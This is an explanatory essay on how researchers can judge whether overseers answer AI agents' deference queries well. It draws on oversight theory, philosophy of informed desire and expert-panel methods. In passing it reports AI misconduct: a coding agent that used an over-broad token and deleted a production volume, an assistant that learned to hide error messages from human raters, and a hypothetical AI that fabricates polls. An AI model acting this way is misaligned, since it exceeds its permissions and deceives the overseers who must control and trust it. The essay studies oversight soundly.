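# Establishing what an overseer would decide with full information

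## Deference queries and why they need a reference judgment

An AI agent makes a deference query when it is unsure whether to act and asks someone else to decide. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks such as sending emails or running commands on a company's servers. The overseer is the person who must approve, change or stop what the agent proposes, although in some experiments a weaker AI model takes that role. Deferring makes sense if the overseer's answer is likely to be better than the agent's guess, but the overseer often knows less about the situation. The agent can explain the situation first, and researchers want to know whether such explanations lead overseers to decide well. To find out, they need an independent account of what a good decision would have been in each case.

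An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for rental firms, shows what can happen when an agent does not ask. According to the founder's account in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent ran into a credentials problem, used an access token with much broader permissions than its purpose required, and deleted a storage volume on the cloud platform Railway with a single call. The call required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. Railway later recovered the files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. A confirmation step would have put the question to a person, but it would not have guaranteed that the person understood what was on the volume.

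### The storage-volume example

Take an agent that runs a company's nightly backups. Tonight's backup will not fit on the disks. The agent finds a storage volume that no program has touched for 14 months and asks the operations manager whether it may delete the volume to make room. The volume looks unused, but it holds the only copy of records under a legal hold, which is an instruction to preserve material that a court or regulator may ask for. The agent and the manager each have part of the picture:

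| Fact | Agent | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| No program has used the volume for 14 months | Knows | Knows, from the request |
| Deleting it would free enough space for tonight | Knows | Knows, from the request |
| The files carry a tag from the legal department | Knows | Does not know |
| No second copy of the files exists | Knows | Does not know |
| The legal hold is still in force | Does not know | Does not know |
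| What a missed backup would cost, and whether other space is available | Does not know | Knows |

The manager can approve, refuse, or ask for more information before she decides. If she sees only a one-line request about an idle volume, she will probably approve it, because she knows well the harm a missed backup can do. If she also knew about the tag and the missing second copy, she would probably refuse, or make the agent wait for the lawyers to reply. The agent is asking for permission, which *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes from asking for a missing fact. But whether she should give permission depends on facts she does not have.

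### Agents that hand control to a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) formalized the idea of an agent that hands over control when unsure. They observed that designers cannot list every bad outcome in a complex environment, and so cannot simply program an agent to avoid them all. Their agent instead plans for the worst case, and at any step it may let a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a human or an existing policy that the designers trust.

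The agent holds a set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from which actions. It reweights them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. A number β, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. At each step the agent takes world-models from heaviest to lightest until their combined weight exceeds β. It then looks for the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

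Suppose the backup agent gives 90 percent of its weight to a world in which nobody needs the volume, 7 percent to a world in which somebody does, and 3 percent to everything else. With β at 0.8, it considers only the first world and deletes the volume. With β at 0.95, it must also consider the second world, where deletion is a disaster worth 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Skipping tonight's backup is then the better plan, because it is worth perhaps 0.4 in both worlds.

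An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, which is why Cohen and Hutter added the mentor. The agent keeps a second set of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor picks the action. Suppose the agent draws a mentor who would find other disk space, for a value of 0.9. That exceeds the agent's worst-case value of 0.4 by 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2 (Cohen and Hutter's example), the agent defers with probability one quarter on that draw. It always defers when its worst-case value is 0, meaning that every available plan ends as badly as possible in at least one of the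 worlds under consideration. The agent therefore defers only if it sees a chance that the mentor would do a good deal better or if it has no plan it can count on, so uncertainty alone is not enough to trigger a query.

Cohen and Hutter assumed that the true world and the true mentor are among this agent's hypotheses. They proved that, in the long run, its policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's and the probability of a query falls to zero. Under the same assumption, they also proved a safety result about events that have never happened before, such as the destruction of the last copy of a record. If such an event is simple enough to compute, then with probability at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w) the agent never causes it for the first time on its own. Here w is the agent's initial weight on the true world-model, and c is a positive constant that depends on the event. The bound approaches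 1 as β approaches 1.

The proof relies on a world-model that matches the true world exactly until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Before then, no evidence can distinguish this model from the true world, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never drops it. The worst-case value of causing the event is therefore always 0, and the agent picks another action or defers.

This agent is an idealization, and Cohen and Hutter note that it is computable in practice only for very simple sets of world-models. Language-model agents must rely on cruder signals of doubt. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. If an agent's queries depend on its stated confidence, an overseer cannot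 infer much about the danger of an action from whether the agent asked.

### What the guarantees assume about the mentor

Cohen and Hutter's results take the mentor's choices as given. The mentor can follow any policy in a countable set, good or bad. The performance result uses the mentor's performance as a lower bound, so the bound is low if the mentor is poor. The safety result does not cover steps at which the mentor picks the action, so it rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause one. If the backup agent defers and the manager deletes the volume, the records are lost even though the theorem holds.

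Other work on mentors has the same structure. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), an agent called Mentee explores only by deferring to its mentor, and it too learns to collect at least as much reward as the mentor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treated the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. They defined the agent's regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's. Their first result is that, in general, an agent either keeps querying the mentor or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. They also gave an algorithm whose regret and rate of queries both go to zero when the mentor's behavior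 is learnable in a standard sense and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones.

Zero regret means only that the agent does as well as the mentor. If a mentor has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, its chance of getting through 100 steps is about 37 percent, and an agent with the same chance has zero regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, and also allows the mentor to be suboptimal.

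A theory of learning can reasonably start by treating the mentor's answers as correct, since the agent has to learn from someone. That assumption does not help a researcher who wants to know whether the mentor answered well. The manager's actual answer is a good standard only if she understood the query, and the researcher is testing whether she did.

An overseer may also approve an action she would not have chosen herself. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches an agent and steps in may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for the mentor ever to stumble into alone. Similarly, the operations manager probably would not have gone looking for an obscure volume to delete, but now that the agent has proposed it, she can approve the deletion with one word. Frequent queries may make this worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper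 on how AI agents should hand over tasks, warns that overseers who receive verification requests too often may come to approve them by rule of thumb. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it. Still, the possibility is another reason not to treat an answer given on a busy evening as the standard.

### Information gap and skill gap

The manager could give the wrong answer because of an information gap or a skill gap. She has an information gap if she lacks facts that she could use correctly if given them. She has a skill gap if she could not use the facts correctly even if she had them all.

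Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give a small example in which the loss from the information gap can be calculated exactly. Earlier theory on whether an AI would let people switch it off assumed that the human knows everything the AI knows, and they dropped that assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. Matching code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Running the old code on the new system is worth -1, running the new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth -5, and doing nothing is worth 0.

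If the assistant always asks, and the person cannot see the type of code, her best rule is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which earns +1 on average. If she could see both facts, she would approve the two matching combinations and refuse the others, which earns (3 + 5)/4, or +2. Not seeing the type of code therefore lowers her average by 1 point. If they cannot share information, their best joint policy is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which earns +1.75 on average. So even with a perfectly rational human, an assistant that shares her goals sometimes does better by not asking.

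Garber and colleagues also proved that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the pair lose nothing by leaving every decision to the human. A complete explanation then closes the information gap. But the result assumes that the human is perfectly rational, which rules out any skill gap.

Both gaps can occur in the storage case. Suppose the agent adds that the files carry a legal tag and that no other copy exists. A manager with only an information gap sees the problem and stops the deletion. A manager with a skill gap may read the same explanation and conclude that the hold lapsed when the project closed, or that it applies only to the lawyers, not to the people who run the disks. She approves the deletion, as she would have without the explanation. An experimenter who sees only the approval cannot tell whether the explanation was poor or the manager was unable to use a good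 one. More facts will help the first manager, but the second needs training or a colleague who knows the law.

### What to compare the manager's answer with

To test an explanation, an experimenter could show one group of managers the bare query and another group the query with the explanation, then count the right answers in each group. The natural standard for a right answer is the full-information decision, which is what this overseer, with her own values, would decide if she knew and understood every fact relevant to the query (what counts as relevant takes some care to settle). Nobody can observe that decision directly, so researchers record a substitute, the reference judgment, and score the actual answer against it.

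Some easier substitutes for a reference judgment do not work. The agent's own opinion is a poor standard, since the agent asked because it was unsure. A change of mind after the explanation shows that the explanation had an effect, but a misleading one can have the same effect. Waiting for the outcome is not much better. The court may never ask for the records, which would make a reckless approval look fine, and if the manager refuses, nobody learns what the deletion would have done.

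Checking the agent's logs afterwards has a more basic limit. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a monitor that must tell from a system's internal record whether the system has departed from its authorized goal. If two possible runs leave the same record but only one departs from the goal, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both, and adding more such monitors does not help. Similarly, the storage volume's tag may look the same whether the lawyers lifted the hold last month or left it in force, and only information from outside the volume can show which. Li and colleagues also argue that checks should come before irreversible actions, which is when the manager has to answer.

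Researchers have three main ways to construct a reference judgment. They can ask a panel of domain experts, here perhaps storage engineers and lawyers, to study the case and settle on an answer. They can give judges all the materials, including the file tags and the hold register, and as much time as they need. Or they can build the task themselves, deciding in advance what is on the volume and what each outcome is worth, so that the correct answer follows from facts they control and the manager cannot see.

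## What it means to decide with full information

A short formula states the target. Let F be a set of facts and let a be one of the options open to the overseer. The expected value of a, given F, is

V(a | F) = Σ P(s | F) · u(a, s),

where the sum runs over every situation s that may be the real one. P(s | F) is the probability that sound reasoning from the facts gives to s, and u(a, s) is how good the option would be in that situation by the overseer's own values. Her best choice given F is the option with the highest V. The full-information decision is her best choice when F contains every relevant fact, and a fact is relevant if learning it could change which option comes first. The legal tag on the files is relevant, while the brand of the disks is not.

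To put invented numbers on the storage case, suppose the manager counts a missed backup as a loss of 2 points and the destruction of records that a court later demands as a loss of 200. She counts losing any other old file as no loss. If the hold is in force, there is an even chance that the court will demand the records, so deleting them has an expected loss of 100. If she must answer yes or no, she should approve the request only if the chance that the volume holds the sole copy of records under a hold that is in force is below 2 percent. Suppose she would put that chance at 1 percent if she saw only the request, and at 40 percent if she knew what the agent knows. The hold is in fact in force, but the court never asks for the records.

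| Facts the manager has | Chance of a live hold | Expected loss if she approves | Loss if she refuses | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bare request | 1% | 1 | 2 | Approve |
| Also what the agent knows | 40% | 40 | 2 | Refuse |
| Everything true tonight | 100% | 100 | 2 | Refuse |
| Also how things turn out | 100% | 0 | 2 | Approve |

### What the definition leaves open

The table shows why researchers have to state which facts they mean. An overseer who knew the outcome would be right to approve. But F should exclude the outcome, because nobody can know it on the night, and people who do know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias).

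It is harder to choose between what the agent knows and everything true at the time. Both standards give the same answer here, but they would differ if the lawyers had lifted the hold last week and left the tag in place. A manager who knew what the agent knows should then refuse, while one who knew everything should approve. If she refused after a complete and honest explanation, her decision would be wrong by the wider standard, even though the agent could not have told her that the hold had been lifted. An experimenter assessing the explanation should therefore use only the combined knowledge of the agent and the manager. Assessing whether it was safe to leave the decision to her requires the wider standard, and the full-information decision uses that one.

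The values in the formula are the manager's own. Suppose her department lost a week of orders the last time a backup was missed, and she now counts another missed backup as a loss of 60. Given what the agent knows, she would approve the deletion, because an expected loss of 40 is smaller than 60. A lawyer might call that a bad decision, but the manager has not misunderstood anything. If researchers scored her decision by the lawyer's values, they would record a disagreement about priorities as a failure of the explanation.

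But the manager also acts for a company. Li and colleagues distinguish the principal, who has the authority to set a system's goal, from the beneficiaries, whose interests the system should serve. The company may have decided that nobody deletes files under a hold, whatever the consequences of a missed backup. An experimenter can treat such a rule as a limit on the manager's options. If the hold is in force, she can't approve the deletion, and she chooses among the remaining options according to her own values.

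The standard also depends on how much reasoning the manager is allowed. Even with the tag and the hold register in front of her, she might need an hour to work out that the hold covers this volume. If the standard gave her only five minutes, it would include the mistakes she makes in a hurry, and a skill gap would go undetected because the reference would share it. With unlimited time and training, it might describe someone who had gone to law school and adopted a lawyer's priorities. The formula therefore assumes that she reasons soundly from the facts to their consequences, however long that takes, and that her priorities stay the same.

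But facts can change priorities too. Suppose the records concern workers injured at one of the company's plants, and after reading their statements, the manager counts the loss of the records as 1,000 points instead of 200. She may have learned how much harm the loss would do, or come to care about people she did not care about before. If her values have changed, it is unclear whether the informed manager is still the right judge for the manager who got the query. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, because several of them define a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed.

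### A person's good as what she would want if fully informed

These theories start from the observation that people often want things that will not benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Her actual desire is a poor guide to her good, but the theorists did not want to replace it with somebody else's opinion, so they proposed to keep her desires as the guide and correct the information behind them. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the underlying intuition is that the ends by which we evaluate a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, adds that such a link between a person's good and her own ends would explain why people normally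 take an interest in their own good.

Richard Brandt worked out a procedure for this in 1979 and called it cognitive psychotherapy. According to Velleman's summary in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), a person repeatedly and vividly represents to herself all the information that could affect her desires, drawing on the accepted science of her day, facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. Whatever she still desires afterwards is rational for her to desire, and Brandt proposed that "good" should mean what is rational to desire in this sense. He called the reflection value-free because it uses facts and logic, and nobody tells her what to want.

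Brandt made some of the choices that the storage case requires, such as limiting the facts to what evidence could establish at the time. Loeb objected that this limit makes a person's good depend, implausibly, on the state of science in her day. The limit is more attractive for a deference query, since the manager has to answer tonight.

In Peter Railton's 1986 version, the informed person gives advice. Something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my actual situation, would want me to want it. The change matters because an informed person's own desires may be useless to someone less informed. If the manager knew everything, she would have no reason to call the lawyers, but the actual manager may be right to call them.

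### Objections to the informed self

Velleman objected to the part of Brandt's procedure in which the person represents the facts to herself. The same facts can be accurately represented in words, numbers or pictures, and she may want different things depending on which she uses. Choosing the right representation requires a view about how strongly the facts ought to influence her, which a value-free procedure cannot supply. The procedure may therefore give several answers, with no way to choose among them.

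Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable as an account of how good a life would be for someone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To rank a person's possible lives, an informed judge must know what each of them is like.
2. Some of this knowledge comes only from living the life.
3. If the judge lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the memories change the later ones. Someone who remembers being a concert pianist cannot find out what it is like to live contentedly in a village without ever having heard of such careers.
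4. If the judge forgets each life before starting the next, she judges each from within. These verdicts can conflict, and when her memory returns, nothing settles which of them to trust.
5. So there is no single standpoint from which she could rank all the lives.

The writer Gwern reconstructed this argument in a forum post, *Against utilitarianism*, and replied that it assumes the judge must never make a mistake. If we allow the judge some mistakes, as every human judge makes, either the judge who remembers or the one who forgets may be good enough. A commenter on the post replied instead that if well-informed versions of a person would disagree about two lives, perhaps neither life is better for her. Both writers give up the idea that full information always yields one exact ranking.

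Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also challenged the informed self's authority. A review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service sets out the reasoning:

1. A person's good must connect with what she cares about.
2. To understand all her options, her informed self may need emotional capacities that she lacks. For example, the informed self must empathize with her friends to grasp how much it hurts them when she freely points out their faults.
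3. With those capacities, the informed self may care about different things.
4. The person may then have no reason of her own to care what the informed self wants for her.

This argument applies to Railton's adviser as much as to Brandt's patient, because the adviser also has different concerns from the person being advised. Rosati also doubted that one person could appreciate every possible life at once, since the traits needed to appreciate one may rule out those needed for another. Living them one after another does not solve the problem, because each life changes the person who moves on to the next. A different order could therefore produce a different final verdict.

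Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defended the informed self against Rosati. He argued that a person's ideals about who she wants to be are already part of what motivates her, so an informed self that starts from her motivations takes those ideals into account. He also argued that memory can preserve an appreciation of different viewpoints, and that changes of desire that come from learning the facts are welcome. For example, someone who wishes she had more empathy may be glad that her informed self has it, though the reply works less well for someone without that wish.

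In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that, in the advice version, the informed self cannot reasonably want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want. Whether a desire is rational for me depends on how I could come to have it, so the information the informed self could reliably convey to me limits what it can recommend.

In the storage case, suppose the manager can also wait an hour for the lawyers, which loses 1 point. With only the agent's facts, waiting has an expected loss of 1 + 0.4 × 2, or 1.8, because there is a 0.4 chance that the hold is live and she will still have to refuse. That is better than refusing at once, which loses 2. A fully informed manager would refuse at once, since she would learn nothing by waiting. If experimenters let participants ask for more information, they should not mark the request wrong just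 because someone who knew everything would not have made it. They can score the final answer after the request, or remove the option and ask for a yes or no.

### Which objections apply to a yes-or-no query

Sobel's objection has little force in the storage case. The manager can learn what the tag means, whether a second copy exists and whether the hold is in force without living anyone else's life. Murphy (1999), who discusses Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, suggested that a theory with a more modest information requirement might escape them. A query about one storage volume requires only modest information. The objection would have more force if an assistant asked its user whether to accept a job abroad on her behalf, because much of what matters is what living abroad would be like for her, and no set of documents can tell her that.

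Velleman's objection does apply. The manager may refuse if she reads about "a 40 percent chance of destroying evidence" and hesitate if she reads about "a 60 percent chance that nobody needs these files", although both describe the same odds. An experimenter can test for this by wording the facts in more than one way. If the answer changes with the wording, the experimenter should record in the reference that this overseer has no settled answer for the case. The experimenter should also vary the order of the facts, because someone who has already approved the deletion may read the tag differently from someone who sees the tag first.

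Whether Rosati's worry about changed values applies depends on what the manager reads. A line in a hold register probably won't change her priorities, but the injured workers' statements might. As a safeguard, researchers can ask her before and after she reads the material how she would weigh a missed backup against lost evidence. If her answers differ, they at least know that the reference judgment comes from someone whose priorities have changed, and they can report the result under both sets of priorities.

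Shemmer's point also matters in practice. The reference can contain facts that the agent could not convey, perhaps because it did not know them or because the manager had only a minute to read. The manager may then fall short of the full-information decision even though she correctly used everything she received.

### Versions in AI alignment

In Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, the agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer rates the action itself, so the agent does not pursue a distant goal by whatever means it can find. Thinking at length gives the overseer more reasoning but no new facts, so a manager who thought about the one-line request for a year would still not know about the tag. Christiano therefore suggested that AI systems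 help the overseer evaluate actions.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit about the facts an overseer would need. The paper calls an AI misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. It argues that, to rule this out, it would be enough to know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always judge correctly whether to endorse that output, a principle it calls informed oversight. "Knew" covers anything contained in the system, including habits from training that the AI cannot put into words but that researchers could detect in its internal activity.

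Informed oversight does not cover harm that depends on facts the AI lacked. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that designs a new compound without knowing that it has destructive properties. They class this as a mistake, which calls for other remedies. In the storage case, the manager would learn about the tag under informed oversight, whether or not the agent mentioned it, but she would not learn whether the lawyers had lifted the hold. She would therefore decide with the pooled knowledge of agent and manager, which is narrower than everything that is true tonight.

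Shah and colleagues describe a related aim for a single output, amplified oversight, which is that human feedback should be as good as if the human understood all the reasons why the AI produced the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. They also describe an AI that abuses the idea of informed agreement by planning a city that most people would dislike, believing they would agree "if they knew better", and fabricating polls to get the plan through. A researcher can safely use the full-information decision to score an answer that an overseer has already given, but an agent that acts on its own estimate of that decision without asking the overseer is no longer deferring to them.

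### Formal models of a partly informed human

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI learns from people's comparisons of its behavior. Earlier theory assumed that these people see everything that happens. In the new model, a sequence of states s describes what really happens, and its return G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards discounted. The human sees only a sequence of observations O(s) and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability she gives to each sequence s′ that might have happened. If each state always produces the same observation, the value of the sequence as it looks to her is

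G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

summed over all the possible sequences s′. The overestimation error is G_obs(s) − G(s) when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the underestimation error is the same with the terms reversed. When she compares two sequences, the chance that she prefers one of them rises with the difference in how good they look to her. In the storage case, with the expected loss of 100 as the true value, deletion is worth −100 but looks like −1 from the bare request. The overestimation error is 99.

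An AI that learns from this feedback learns to maximize G_obs. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant that installs software learns to hide error messages, because a human who sees no error tends to assume that the installation worked. G_obs and G use the same reward function, so comparing them keeps the human's values fixed. But B can be any probability distribution, whether it comes from careful reasoning or from a misreading, so an error in G_obs can come from an information gap, a skill gap or both.

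Garber and colleagues model a yes-or-no decision directly. Chance selects a state S from a known distribution. The human receives an observation O_H and the AI receives an observation O_A, and the chance of each pair depends on S. The AI can act, shut itself off or wait for the human, who then approves the action or switches the AI off. Both get the payoff u_a(S) if the action goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not. These definitions give three standards for the same query:

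- A human who knew the state would approve if u_a(S) > u_o(S).
- A human who knew only the two observations would approve if the expected value of u_a(S) − u_o(S), given O_H and O_A, was above zero.
- The actual human knows O_H and the fact that the AI waited.

The last of these facts can be useful. In the best joint policy for their file-deletion example, the assistant asks only about new code, so the human can infer from the query which kind of code the assistant has.

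Garber and colleagues call the AI's observation redundant if it adds nothing about the state once the human's observation is known. The AI can then always defer without lowering the pair's expected payoff, even if neither knows the full state. This is why deferring after a complete explanation doesn't lower that payoff in their model. The human can still be wrong about the state, as the manager would be if the lawyers had lifted the hold without telling anyone.

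Amplified oversight also has a formal version, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). In this version, the human can assess every course of events and is right about which features it has. Translating the AI's internal representation into her concepts would be one way to achieve this. If she understands only some cases, her judgments in those cases still determine what she would want in all the others, provided that the features of every other case are a linear combination of the features of cases she understands. For example, if a manager has judged one case about a missed backup and another about lost evidence, she has shown how she would weigh the two together, as long as the losses add up. If she has never judged a case about lost evidence, we can't infer from her choices about backups how much she cares about it.

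### Facts, inference and values

Lang and colleagues' model separates what the human observes, what she concludes and what she values. A reference judgment correspondingly needs the relevant facts, a sound inference from them and the overseer's own values. The manager's approval may come from an information gap or a skill gap, or from caring more about tonight's backup than about the lawsuit. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work by Mindermann and Armstrong showing that, without further assumptions, one cannot infer both a person's values and how she makes decisions from her behavior.

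Researchers also have to check a manager's beliefs and what she cares about in different ways. The philosopher David Enoch, whom Gwern's post quotes, points out that we have reason to put fresh batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct. Similarly, whether a hold is in force and what it covers do not depend on what the manager believes, so researchers can look for mistakes in her beliefs about them. How much she cares about a missed backup is much less like the time. Researchers can ask her about it, but they have no independent measure to correct her answer.

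The three ways of building a reference supply these ingredients differently:

| Construction | Facts | Inference | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of domain experts | The case file and what the experts already know | The experts' training and discussion | The experts' own, unless their instructions set a standard |
| Judge with all the materials and unlimited time | All the materials | The judge's own reasoning, without time pressure | The judge's own |
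| Task built by the experimenters | Set in advance | Calculated from the rules of the task | Payoffs that the experimenters choose |

Lawyers and storage engineers have the skills the manager lacks, but they may bring their own priorities. If the manager studies the hold register for an afternoon, her decision will reflect her own values, but she may still misread the register. Studies of "correct voting", which compare people's votes with the votes they would have cast if fully informed, face the same difficulty. Experimenters who design the task know the facts and can calculate the answer, but they have to get participants to treat the assigned payoffs as their own.

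## Panels of domain experts

A panel of storage engineers and records lawyers has the skills the manager lacks, but its members may not share her priorities. The panel therefore works best when the right answer depends on facts its members can check.

### How a panel reaches an answer

The researcher first has to decide who counts as an expert, and long experience alone does not qualify someone. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition is valid only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A storage engineer who deletes the wrong volume probably gets that feedback the next morning, but a lawyer who keeps too many records may never learn that no court would have asked for them, and so may remain too cautious. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026),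 a white paper from the authors' company, Forum AI, cites Kahneman and Klein's argument in describing how the company builds panels to evaluate AI systems. Forum AI gives candidates practice cases before they join a panel and checks how carefully they reason, not whether they reach the company's own answer.

The experts then study the case separately. If the lawyer hears the engineer say "delete it" before she has opened the file, their two answers give the researcher less information than independent answers would. The researcher also hides the manager's answer and any AI output under evaluation, since experts who have seen an answer may shift their own toward it.

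Once the answers are in, the researcher measures chance-corrected agreement. For two raters the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Suppose two experts each refuse 90 of 100 deletion requests and agree on 86. If they had refused at random at the same rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Kappa is therefore only 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance, and Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67. Neither statistic measures accuracy, since two lawyers who misread a clause in the same way still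 count as agreeing.

The researcher then combines the answers, usually by majority vote. Some researchers add adjudication, in which the experts discuss the cases they disagree on or another expert decides them. If nobody can settle a case, the researcher can exclude it.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Suppose each of three experts is wrong on 20 percent of cases, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two experts are wrong (probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three are (probability 0.2³ = 0.008). The total is 10.4 percent, about half the error rate of a single expert. With five experts, the majority's error rate falls to 5.8 percent.

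But experts who read the same file will often make the same mistakes. Suppose that the file misleads every expert in 10 percent of cases, perhaps because the hold register is out of date, and that in the remaining cases each expert errs independently one time in nine. Each expert is still wrong on 20 percent of cases overall. The majority of three is now wrong on 13.1 percent and the majority of five on 11.0 percent, and adding more experts can't bring the error rate below 10 percent. Voting also makes errors more likely on cases that most experts get wrong. If three independent experts each have a 60 percent chance of error, their majority has a 64.8 percent chance of error.

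An experiment with non-experts gives some idea of how much voting helps in practice. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer multiple-choice questions with and without an AI assistant. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU collection. The other answered questions from the QuALITY collection about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. Each group's vote gave more weight to more confident members.

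| Condition | Exam questions, average person | Exam questions, vote of four | Timed reading, average person | Timed reading, vote of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 57.2% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| With the assistant | 75.4% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 86.0% |

Without the assistant, voting added almost 9 points on the exam questions, where one person may know what another does not. It added little on the stories, which nobody had time to read in full. With the assistant, voting helped more on the stories than on the exam questions. A plausible explanation is that people could check the assistant's claims about a story by searching the text, so they caught different mistakes. They could not do this on the exam questions, and Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted confident false claims. Even among the 84 exam questions on which the assisted group was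 most confident, 19 percent of its answers were wrong. Experts who consult the same AI model or the same out-of-date register could share errors in the same way.

### Adjudicating questions about patients' records

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could answer clinical questions from the files of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors treat over many years. The files had a median of 55 documents each. For reference answers, Moll and colleagues used a panel that went through every step, including adjudication and exclusion. They chose 100 patients and asked five questions about each. Two oncologists from a group of four answered each patient's questions from the chart, without seeing each other's answers or the output of any AI system. A senior hematologist reviewed every disagreement.

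The two oncologists agreed directly on 65.2 percent of the 500 questions. Another 28.6 percent entered the reference after adjudication, and the researchers excluded the remaining 6.2 percent. Agreement was lower on questions that required more reasoning:

| What the question required | Asked | Kept | Kappa before adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one record | 200 | 200 | 0.69 |
| Relating events over time | 200 | 179 | 0.60 |
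| Applying clinical criteria across documents and dates | 100 | 90 | 0.57 |

Most of the disagreements did not matter clinically. Among the adjudicated cases, the hematologist classed 39.2 percent as equivalent or interchangeable answers, 36.4 percent as differences without clinical significance, and only 8.4 percent as clinically significant disagreements. Someone who saw only the 65.2 percent figure would think the oncologists differed on substance far more often than they did.

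The exclusions removed about a tenth of the questions in each of the two harder groups and none of the simple lookups. Leaving out a question that has no defensible single answer is reasonable, but the remaining test is easier than the work it represents. In an experiment on deference queries, the same rule could remove the cases in which an overseer most needs a good explanation.

Adjudication also left some reference errors, meaning cases in which the reference judgment is not what a fully informed person would have decided. In one run, the best AI system's answers differed from the reference on 115 of the 469 remaining questions. The hematologist examined these and found that the AI was right and the reference wrong on 11, and that both answers were defensible on another 39. The reference was therefore wrong on at least 2.3 percent of the 469 questions. The check covered only questions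 on which the AI and the reference differed, so it would have missed any on which both were wrong in the same way.

The hematologist also reviewed a reference that included their own earlier decisions. To check the new classifications, Moll and colleagues had one of the oncologists classify 46 of the 115 cases again without seeing the first verdicts. Kappa was 0.67 across six categories and 0.80 when they merged these into three levels of severity.

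### Sandwiching and answer keys written by experts

Experts can also grade the result of an experiment after others have done the work. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who cannot do the task reliably alone, and that of experts, who can. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well they succeeded. A test of deference queries fits this design if the manager is the non-expert, the agent is the model and the panel grades the manager's decisions.

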